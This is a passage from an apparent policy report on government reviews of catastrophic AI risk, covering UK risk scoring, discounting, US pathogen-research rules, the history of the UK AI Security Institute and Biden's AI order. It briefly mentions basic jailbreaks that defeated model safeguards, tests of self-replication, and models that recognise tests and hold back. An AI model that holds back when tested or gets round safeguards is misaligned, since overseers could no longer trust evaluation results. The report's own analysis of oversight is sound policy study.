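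Officials will not know these percentages exactly. If they can say only that 5% to 25% of the general research and 40% to 80% of the safety research is additional, the result with equal weights lies between a fall of 12 and a rise of 12. That range still helps them decide which evidence to collect. The facility could follow up applicants who narrowly missed an award to see how many did the work anyway. It could also record whether a project would have started later without the award, since bringing dangerous work forward by a year is different from creating it. If chips are scarce, it should find out who went without them because of the state's purchase.

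*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds a similar reversal in a much more elaborate model of rules for slowing AI development. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development has to go so slowly to stay under the ceiling that small monthly dangers add up over a longer period. Under the same assumption, a pause that lets safety research continue lowers the chance by 20.5 points. The figures depend on the model's conventions, but they are a reason not to assume that a cautious-sounding rule reduces risk.

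### Scoring likelihood and impact

The units of risk in the example are arbitrary. To give them meaning, reviewers have to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be with and without the action.

Britain scores national emergencies in its classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The public version, the *National Risk Register 2023*, sets out the method. The department responsible for a risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after officials have discounted highly unlikely ones. It then estimates the chance of this happening at least once within five years, or within two years for a malicious act such as a terrorist attack. To estimate the chance of a malicious act, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. They also score the impact in seven areas, including human welfare,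 essential services and the economy, and combine the results.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The method's strengths are that officials can compare a flood with a cyber attack on the same scale, panels of outside experts challenge the scores, and lines on the charts show the uncertainty. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, so the method evidently works across a wide range of subjects.

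The scoring works less well at the extremes. An event with a 20% chance of killing 2,000 people and one with a 0.1% chance of killing ten million both get the top score for deaths, but the first looks worse because it gets a 4 for likelihood and the second gets a 1. Yet the expected number of deaths is 400 for the first and 10,000 for the second. Officials might even leave out the second event as a highly unlikely variation. The bands are also too wide to show the effect of most single actions. A programme that tripled the chance of a disaster from 1.5% to 4.5% would leave the disaster's likelihood score at 3. This does little harm to emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds and generators to have ready, but somebody reviewing a programme for catastrophic risk should keep the underlying percentages and death tolls.

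The Covid-19 pandemic tested the method. UK officials had long ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks in the register, but the country was still badly prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found several flaws in the state's preparation. As summarised by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, these included relying too much on a single scenario, an influenza-like illness, and focusing on dealing with the disease's impact instead of preventing its spread. The assessment of risk also had too little connection to the strategy for dealing with it.

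The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government move away from single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. It also recommended abolishing the "lead government department" model for emergencies that affect the whole country, and having the Cabinet Office monitor other departments' preparedness. The government had already broadened its pandemic scenario in 2023, but the 2026 guide still describes reasonable worst cases as the basis of planning. A review of AI programmes would do better to score at least a moderate, a severe and an extreme scenario for each serious harm, and to estimate separately how far the programme changes each scenario.

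The UK government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, so it appears in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 rather than on the matrix. The analysis says that assessments based on probability are less effective for chronic risks because of their "systemic and enduring nature". It used workshops and scenarios instead and did not score the 26 risks for likelihood or impact. The AI entry covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, cyber attacks and help with designing biological weapons. It names AISI as an example of what the government does to reduce the danger and cites the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the economic benefits, but it does not assess whether the plan might add to the danger.

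Officials could score a narrow scenario, such as criminals using a model to shut down a water company, because it is a discrete event, though there are good reasons not to invent a number for something as broad as "AI". They have begun to do some of this indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, departments must show how chronic risks such as AI affect the sudden emergencies for which they are responsible. DSIT's own AI risk register also includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in Hansard.

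American agencies have also found it difficult to score risks. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined AI risk assessments that federal agencies had sent to the Department of Homeland Security, each covering a particular sector. All the agencies had identified ways organisations used AI, but none had measured both how likely a harm was and how large it would be, so none could match its countermeasures to the level of risk.

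### The American law on catastrophic risk

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years (RAND, 2024). The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

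This was a good mandate by the standards of the British commitment of 2021. It had named leaders, a defined subject, a time horizon and a report for Congress. The department published the assessment in late October 2024. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, carried it out and covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

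An assessment of this kind helps a government decide how much attention AI deserves compared with other dangers. It also covers the extremes that the British register misses by using reasonable worst cases. But it is organised by hazard, and federal programmes may affect the risk from AI in a way that they can't affect the chance of a volcanic eruption. The federal government funds AI research, buys AI systems and controls exports of AI chips. To learn whether one of those programmes raises or lowers the risk, officials would have to start from the programme. They could use RAND's work as a baseline, but they would need the second and third steps of the review to say how much the programme changed the risk.

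### Appraising rare and extreme harms

Unlike a risk matrix, cost-benefit appraisal weighs the harms of an action against its benefits. An appraiser puts a money value on as many effects as possible, multiplies uncertain effects by their probability and reduces later ones by a discount rate. This is a sensible way to choose between two routes for a bypass, but the valuation, the probabilities and the discount rate all cause problems when one of the possible effects is a rare catastrophe.

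The most obvious problem is estimating the probability of a disaster. Suppose a programme brings benefits of £500 million and carries a small chance of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is £100 million and the programme easily passes a cost-benefit test. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is £1 billion and the programme fails. For a danger that has never occurred, officials have no data for choosing between these two probabilities, so whoever picks the figure in effect makes the decision.

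Discounting makes distant harms count for less. The rate in the UK government's Green Book is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years of a proposal, so damage of £1 billion in year 30 counts as about £356 million today. The government calculates the rate as δ + L + μg, where δ is people's impatience to have benefits now, L is an allowance for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks, and μg reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and so value an extra pound less. In the *Green Book supplementary guidance*, δ is 0.5% and L is 1.0%, which leaves 2.0% for μg.

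L accounts for possible disruptions not directly connected with the proposal, and the larger it is, the more an appraiser should favour benefits that arrive soon. Without it, the £1 billion of damage in year 30 would count as about £477 million. Expecting a catastrophe therefore makes it harder to justify spending to prevent a later one. Discounting for L makes sense for a bypass, which will be of little use if disaster strikes first, but not for a proposal that could itself change the chance of disaster, because the formula treats that chance as fixed.

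London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* reports that a review of the guidance also raised the concern that officials read appraisals too narrowly. The new edition is more explicit that the ratio of benefits to costs should not decide the matter alone, and that decision-makers should also consider risk, uncertainty and effects without a money value. This lets an official describe an extreme risk to a minister in words, but it does not require anyone to look for such risks.

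On 30 June 2026 the Treasury also published an independent study of the discount rate, together with its response, in *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). Freeman and Groom (2026) provided the technical annexes in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment on the review by the IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, singled out "social insurance". In work on discounting, this term means the extra value of spending that brings the greatest benefits when everyone is worse off, rather than its usual meaning of public schemes that pool risks such as unemployment, sickness and old age. Stockpiles, backup systems and other defences against catastrophe fit that description well, so an appraiser who took this extra value into account would discount their benefits less.

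Until there is a better method, officials can calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to cancel out a programme's benefits. In the example with benefits of £500 million and a £1 trillion disaster, that chance is 1 in 2,000. A panel of experts can more easily say whether they are confident that the chance is well below 1 in 2,000 than estimate the chance itself. If they disagree widely, officials can report the disagreement to the minister, who is more likely to notice it than if the experts' views were combined into a single number.

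### Choosing what to do

The closest precedent for the fifth step is the American review of publicly funded research on dangerous pathogens. In both cases, the state may fund work that could help cause a catastrophe because it hopes to learn how to prevent one.

In 2024 the US government combined its 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies for overseeing risky biological research into a new policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and research institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. He called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function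 research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, and gave the White House's science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

The office missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In the meantime, the order had suspended potentially dangerous projects, and institutions did not know which rules would replace the ones they had prepared for.

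The policy of July 2026 contains a version of each of the four choices:

- **Proceed.** If neither the researcher nor the funding agency finds that a project could make a pathogen more dangerous, it goes ahead, though the researcher must keep checking.
- **Add conditions.** The funding terms may require strict cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory or controls on how researchers share results. A panel at the research institution checks at least once a year that they comply.
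- **Redesign.** Researchers change a potentially dangerous experiment so that it will not produce the dangerous result. An independent review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days.
- **Stop.** Federal money may not go to research with a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be severe. If a project under way may meet that description, the researcher must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

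The rules also address reviewers who favour their own side. The researcher makes the first judgement, which is practical because the researcher knows the project best, but the researcher also wants the money. The institution's panel must therefore have at least five expert members without conflicts of interest, and the national review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. A researcher who deliberately gives a false answer can lose federal funding for up to five years. However, federal funding agencies set up the national body, officials may sit on it, and it can only make recommendations, leaving the decision to the agency that wants to fund the work.

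It is too early to judge whether the policy reduces risk, since research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their panels. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) say it could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. The effect of a ban depends on the counterfactual. If the banned experiment would have led to a vaccine, people will die for lack of it, and if a private laboratory carries out the experiment anyway, the ban may have achieved little. The US government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all such privately funded work.

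A review of AI programmes could borrow most of this structure. The pathogen policy counts building high-security laboratories as research, so a public body that applied the same rule to AI would review a supercomputer as well as the projects that use it. The policy itself barely covers AI. It exempts purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved, though its rules do apply once somebody plans to create a dangerous organism that a computer has designed. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in this field without banning its use in hazardous projects.

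The pathogen rules list seven outcomes that make an experiment dangerous, and a biologist can usually tell whether an experiment aims at one of them. Applying the model to AI is also difficult because an official reviewing a computing facility has no such list and will often have only a range of possible outcomes, from harm to benefit. It then makes sense to look first for conditions or a redesign that would improve the result across most of that range. In the invented example, moving ten units of computing from general to safety research turned a rise of 4 into a fall of 4 without cancelling the facility. Stopping is the better choice when the worst plausible outcome is extreme and no condition would prevent it, or when the state could not undo the action later.

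### Repeating the review

How often a public body should review its actions depends on how fast the facts change. Under the pathogen policy, the White House's science office must review the rules at least every four years, but each approved project is checked at least once a year. Researchers must also stop whenever new results increase the danger, so the government can react between scheduled reviews.

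Britain's arrangements for AI are slower. The government plans to publish another Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could mean 2029. The first edition described itself as a snapshot, and its figure for the growth of computing in AI came from a 2023 report, so the figure was already two years old when the analysis was published. The National Risk Register has no fixed schedule either, and the government says only that it updates the register "at appropriate intervals" as part of a continuous process.

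A yearly review, with a few triggers for an earlier one, would suit AI programmes better. The triggers might include a test showing that a model has a new dangerous ability, a serious incident, or a fall in the price of computing that lets researchers do elsewhere what they used to do in the public facility. The UK government also advises officials to plan an evaluation while designing a proposal, which is particularly useful for estimating the counterfactual. If the managers of the invented facility recorded at the start that they expected 10% of its general research to be additional, they could check a year later what the unsuccessful applicants had done. If the true figure turned out to be 20%, they would know that the facility had been adding to the risk, and they could change the allocation before the next round of awards.

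## 2023 to 2025: Britain builds a technical institute inside government

In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave these figures in its first progress report. They gave the government a baseline, but they covered only one department and one kind of specialist, which fell well short of the evaluation of expertise that ministers had promised in 2021.

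Ministers had set up the Taskforce to improve on that baseline. Ritchie and colleagues write that ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 strengthened fears that existing regulators might not be enough to deal with AI. Computer Weekly reported that the government announced the new body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, which gave it a more direct route to decision-makers than the Office for AI had.

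### A start-up under civil service rules

Hogarth described the Taskforce as "a start-up inside government" that would test the most advanced models. He argued that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get oversight of such a complicated technology right, and Hogarth quoted this as a challenge.

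The advisory board brought AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano together with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. The 2021 strategy had listed much the same partners for its work on catastrophic risk but had not assigned anyone to bring them together, which was now the Taskforce's job.

The Taskforce also drew on outside organisations, because it had only months to prepare for an international AI Safety Summit in November. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October and over 20 by the following February.

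The Taskforce still had to follow Whitehall's rules. DSIT's most senior official remained accountable for its spending, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. The Taskforce relied on the department's normal policy for conflicts of interest. This deserved some attention because several recruits had worked for, or closely with, the companies whose models they would test. Such people know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, but they may also have friends there or hope to return.

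### The Institute's mandate

At the Bletchley Park summit, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The government also made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its mission, set out in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid AI advances that few people foresaw.

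This was a much better mandate than the catastrophic-risk commitment of 2021. It named a responsible body and a chair, and set out four areas for testing: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of a system. The government also promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed that much.

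The mandate was vaguer about how AISI's work would be used. AISI was to share its findings "appropriately", which left it to decide how much to tell the public. Nobody was required to act on the findings. DSIT wrote that AISI was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release systems.

Refusing to issue a pass or fail is defensible. DSIT warned in the same document that tests might not find the limits of what a model could do, so an official "safe" label would have given the public more confidence than the evidence justified. A developer could also have pointed to the label after an accident. But without a pass or fail, a company could receive an alarming result and carry on.

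The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. DSIT kept both jobs as policy work when AISI became separate. This was sensible, since a tester who also promotes the technology has a conflict of interest, but it left the people best able to recognise a dangerous capability outside the teams that decided what the state would fund, build and buy. Ministers gave AISI the functions of testing, research and sharing information. It could offer technical support to other parts of government, but ministers did not ask it to review public-sector actions.

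### Pay, exceptions and short contracts

In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that the hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Companies offered them more money, prestige and the chance to learn from the best teams. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote.

The government nevertheless paid well above its normal scales. The Stack, a technology news site, found AISI advertising salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager*, a job advert with the same salary range, shows how DSIT reached these sums. At the lowest of three levels, a recruit received a base salary of £42,495 and a "technical talent allowance" of at least £42,505. At the highest level, the base was £68,770 and the allowance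 was up to £66,230. The allowance let DSIT pay specialists more without changing the salary scale for everyone else, but a specialist who moved to a government job without it would lose about half of their income.

Higher pay did not solve the problem of slow hiring. People in this market normally go from application to first day at work in a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service recruitment, which by law normally requires fair and open competition. It can allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them, and in 2024 AISI asked it for help.

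The two bodies piloted "class approvals", in which the Commission approves a type of job and a selection method in advance so that the department can make several appointments without seeking approval for each one. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission was satisfied enough to let DSIT make more appointments this way, and has since offered the method to other organisations.

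It also publishes the most senior ones. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers the six months from April 2025 and lists 15 AISI appointments. They include heads of testing and of alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), a chief information security officer and several engineers. Pay Band 2 is normally a director's grade, but the list also covers people who earn that much without holding the grade, which is why it includes software engineers. All 15 were temporary and approved for 24 months.

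Hogarth wrote gratefully of AI researchers who had been telling people in their networks to join. Recruiting through networks without open competition is an efficient way to find rare specialists, but it may also produce a team of people who know each other and share the same assumptions about which risks matter. The interviews and the published list guard against favouritism but do less to ensure a range of views.

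Secondments brought in people who did not want to leave their jobs. Yarin Gal became a research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came to help design tests of AI's effects on society. An advert by the AI Safety Institute (AISI) for four technical posts offered loans, secondments and temporary contracts of 12 to 24 months. Short stays suit a field that changes quickly, but AISI has to keep replacing people who know how its tests work.

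Higher pay could not remove obstacles such as security clearance rules, rigid promotion and name-blind recruitment, all of which former AISI adviser Peter Wallich criticised. Clearance is a particular problem because AISI recruits worldwide and its tests sometimes involve classified information. Wallich told GovInsider that standardised interview panels can also fail to recognise unusual technical talent.

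Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do. Keeping those staff may be harder. In 2026, AISI advertised for a pay specialist, on a salary of £44,620, who could develop "non-standard reward approaches". AISI said in the advert that recruitment and retention were top priorities for its director and chief technical officer.

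### Staff and budget

AISI at first measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI. It later published the number of technical staff instead.

| Date | Technical staff | Combined frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
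| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |
| Year to March 2026 | Over 100 | Not given |

Years of experience are an odd measure, because one person with ten years counts as much as ten people with one year each, and the total doesn't show whether the team can test for biological as well as cyber risks. It does show that growth slowed, since the total tripled in the seven weeks before the summit and then rose by only 18 years by January. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that David Krueger was returning to academic work and that Rumman Chowdhury, recruited as a research director in October, would collaborate in other ways. Hogarth aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024.

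Technical staff make up less than half of the organisation. AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert that still used the organisation's old name, put the total staff at around 250. The rest include policy, operations and strategy staff, whom a testing body inside government needs to get its results to others.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year on its website. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for AISI from the research budget for the four years from 2026–27. That averages £60 million a year, about 9% less than £66 million even before inflation, though AISI may also receive money from other budgets. The £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT has for research and development over the same period. That share may be enough, since testing a model costs far less than building one,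 but the planned budget was flat while the number and ability of the models kept growing.

### One evaluation, from access to minister

To evaluate a model, AISI first needs access, which developers grant voluntarily because AISI has no legal power to demand it. By March 2026, according to DSIT, AISI had turned the political promises made at Bletchley into access agreements with the major frontier developers. Suppose one of these companies plans to release a new model in a month, and AISI wants to know how much the model could help a criminal break into a company's network.

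The testers first work out what the harm would look like in practice. For a cyber test, they can ask the National Cyber Security Centre. For chemistry and biology, they work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. They then turn the harm into tasks, ranging from those an apprentice could manage to those that would require an expert with years of experience. A simple task might be to find a flaw the testers have planted in a practice network and use it to retrieve a file. Because the testers know what is in the file, they can score each attempt automatically.

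Next the testers run the model on the tasks, linking it to software that lets it type commands, read the results and try again. A model that can only answer questions may look harmless, even though it could do real damage once connected to the right tools. A badly equipped model will also do worse in the test than in a skilled criminal's hands, and DSIT had warned of this "evaluation-capability gap" when it founded AISI. AISI was already working hard on agents, as models equipped with such software are called, by May 2024, when it reported that its own ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants.

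Other testers examine the safeguards, since a highly capable model with strong protection may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. AISI published its first results in May 2024, from tests of models that were already public. Its *Fourth progress report* says that even basic attempts could get around the models' safeguards. Some models also supplied knowledge that could be used for harmful as well as useful purposes, but they struggled in other areas.

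AISI then reports the weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them before release, as OpenAI did with the biological-weapons flaws that AISI found in GPT-5. Officials receive the findings too. DSIT intended AISI to feed information to the department's central AI risk function, which keeps the AI risk register. AISI also has a more direct route to the Prime Minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

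A minister who receives a worrying test result can press the developer to delay, warn hospitals and power companies, or ask for more tests. The minister's officials need to understand what the result means to help choose between these options. Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed a course on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. However, Wallich says that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment. If the tests take six weeks and the company releases the model after four, the public will already be using it when the minister gets the results.

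### Computing power and Inspect

AISI usually tests a company's unreleased model on the company's computers. It needs its own machines for other work, such as retraining an open-weight model to see what it can do without safeguards, or studying a model's inner workings. The Taskforce began with help from the Prime Minister's data science team and supported the plan for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. The government promised AISI priority access to the national AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI. Ministers announced the supercomputer in September 2023 and it launched in July 2025, so AISI spent most of its first two years without it.

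Computing power also makes results more reliable by letting testers repeat each task more often. Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 50%. In ten attempts, it will succeed between three and seven times in about 89% of cases, so a tester could easily record a score of 30% or 70%. In a hundred attempts, it will succeed between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of cases. A tester who wants to know whether a new model is 10 percentage points better than the last one therefore needs far more than ten attempts. Testing one model on 100 tasks with 100 attempts at each takes 10,000 runs, and a single run may take an agent hours.

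AISI wrote its own software, called Inspect, to manage such work. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a method by which the model attempts them and a rule for scoring the answers. A tester can swap models and keep everything else the same, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models than from how two teams set up the test. In 2023, by contrast, companies commonly reported results from their own tests under their own conditions.

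In May 2024 AISI made Inspect free for anyone to use and change. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* describes it as a way to help a wide range of groups develop their own tests. Testers can use the public software while keeping dangerous questions on a secure computer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that by November 2026 several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, were using Inspect. They think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps funding it. Inspect may be AISI's most lasting influence abroad, because other countries can keep using it even if a developer stops giving Britain access to its models.

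### The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025

For two years the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of how AI had changed over that time. It draws on tests of more than 30 leading models since November 2023, in areas including cyber security, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people.

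The main results, some of them as reported by the news site DIGIT, were these:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 | About 50% |
| Expert-level cyber tasks, needing up to ten years' experience | No model had completed one | First model completed one |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success two years before | Over 40% |
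| Scientific knowledge | Not given | Better than PhD-level researchers |

AISI also found that models could help people without scientific training succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. This finding probably matters more for biological risk than the knowledge tests do, because would-be attackers can find many facts in a library but have usually had nobody to explain why an experiment failed.

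The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction doubled roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold over the two years of testing. A typical AISI contract also lasts two years. If the trend continued, a specialist who arrived when models could complete a one-hour task would leave when models could complete an eight-hour one, and would have had to replace most of the tests in between.

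The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) stresses that these were controlled tests. A practice network may have no defenders watching for an intruder, so a 50% success rate does not mean that half of real attacks would work. The tests can also understate a model's ability if the testers equip it badly or it recognises the test and holds back. The trend is more reliable than any single percentage because many of these errors affect old and new models alike, but it becomes less certain as models get better at recognising tests.

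By late 2026 the percentages were already mainly of historical interest. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models could manage had kept doubling every eight months, it would have almost tripled within a year of publication. According to Hansard, AISI had since tested Anthropic's much more capable Mythos and Fable models, as one of a handful of organisations with access before their release. In its November letter to the Prime Minister, AISI raised the larger question of whether human oversight could keep up.

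techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, notes that AISI plans further editions. More frequent ones would be useful, because an annual report on abilities that double in eight months is out of date for much of its life. In its recommendations AISI called for safeguards that keep up with capabilities, rigorous independent testing and more collaboration. It addressed these to government, industry and researchers in general, and none of them asks the state to examine its own programmes.

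### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous year, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle said in the announcement that the Institute's work "won't change".

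In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of DSIT would deal with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and work on AI assurance. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament ten days after the speech, Kyle added that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The new name also had a political purpose. "This is a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress," Kyle told Axios, whose *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that members of the US Congress wanted to rename the American institute too.

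In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a range of harms to people might now go unaddressed, and that public opinion could turn against AI as a result. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Britain had also joined the United States that week in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

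The 2023 founding document lists biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the first things AISI would test, which supports the critics on this point. Kyle was therefore wrong to suggest that the priorities had never included these issues. The document also defines "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack and "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI. By those definitions, most of AISI's work on weapons and loss of control was safety work, and it remained so after the institute took a name that referred to national security.

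AISI's remit on catastrophic risk, however, changed very little. Kyle told the committee that the danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore it. AISI's appointments later in 2025 also suggest continuity, since it hired a head of alignment and a lead engineer for societal impacts. Before the change, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". In July 2025 a minister's answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), used the similar phrase "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

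With about 100 technical staff, AISI had good reason to concentrate on dangers that few others could test for. University researchers can study whether a recruitment tool discriminates, because that needs no classified information. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. This wider remit mattered because an open-weight model can spread without any company's permission, and its developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

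The stronger objection to the narrower remit is that, by moving bias elsewhere, DSIT took its best testers further from the AI systems that public bodies run. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases arose from governments' own automated checks on welfare payments. Public bodies' AI systems rarely threaten a catastrophe today, but officials who examined them would have practised judging a programme that their own colleagues wanted to succeed.

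AISI's narrower focus on crime did not prevent criminal misuse either. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons, according to Hansard, that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. This resulted more from AISI's lack of legal powers than from its remit.

The February 2025 announcement also included an agreement between the government and Anthropic. The company would explore how its Claude models could improve public services and would continue to work with AISI, which tests those models. The Sovereign AI unit made the agreement, not AISI, but both belonged to DSIT and answered to the same minister, who hoped that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and so increase its use. The department therefore had a reason to welcome reassuring test results, though AISI went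 on to find serious flaws in Anthropic's products.

The way DSIT judges its own performance does little to correct this. Its 2025–26 annual report places AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust", and the only indicator under that heading is the share of adults who say they have recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. None of the department's ten principal risks in March 2026 concerns harm from advanced AI, although DSIT says the list covers the greatest challenges to society and the economy as well as to its own work. One of the ten is failing to spot important new technologies, which DSIT tries to prevent through better horizon scanning. It describes the danger as a loss of strategic advantage and economic growth.

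## 2023 to 2026: the United States gives, withdraws and rewrites its mandates

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 federal bodies tasks on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. An executive order binds agencies without a vote in Congress, but a later president can cancel it without one too. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American commitments were much clearer than those British ministers had made in 2021 and let fade, but most of them ended that day.

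### What Biden told agencies to do

Biden gave most tasks to a named official, with a number of days in which to finish. These four bore most directly on catastrophe:

- Commerce Department, 90 days: make companies report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (more than any known model had used by then), along with the results of their safety tests.
- Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, 90 days and then yearly: assess how AI could make power, water and similar systems more vulnerable to failure or attack.
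- Department of Homeland Security, 180 days: evaluate how AI could help somebody develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Energy Department, 270 days: develop tools to test whether a model's outputs could create nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats.

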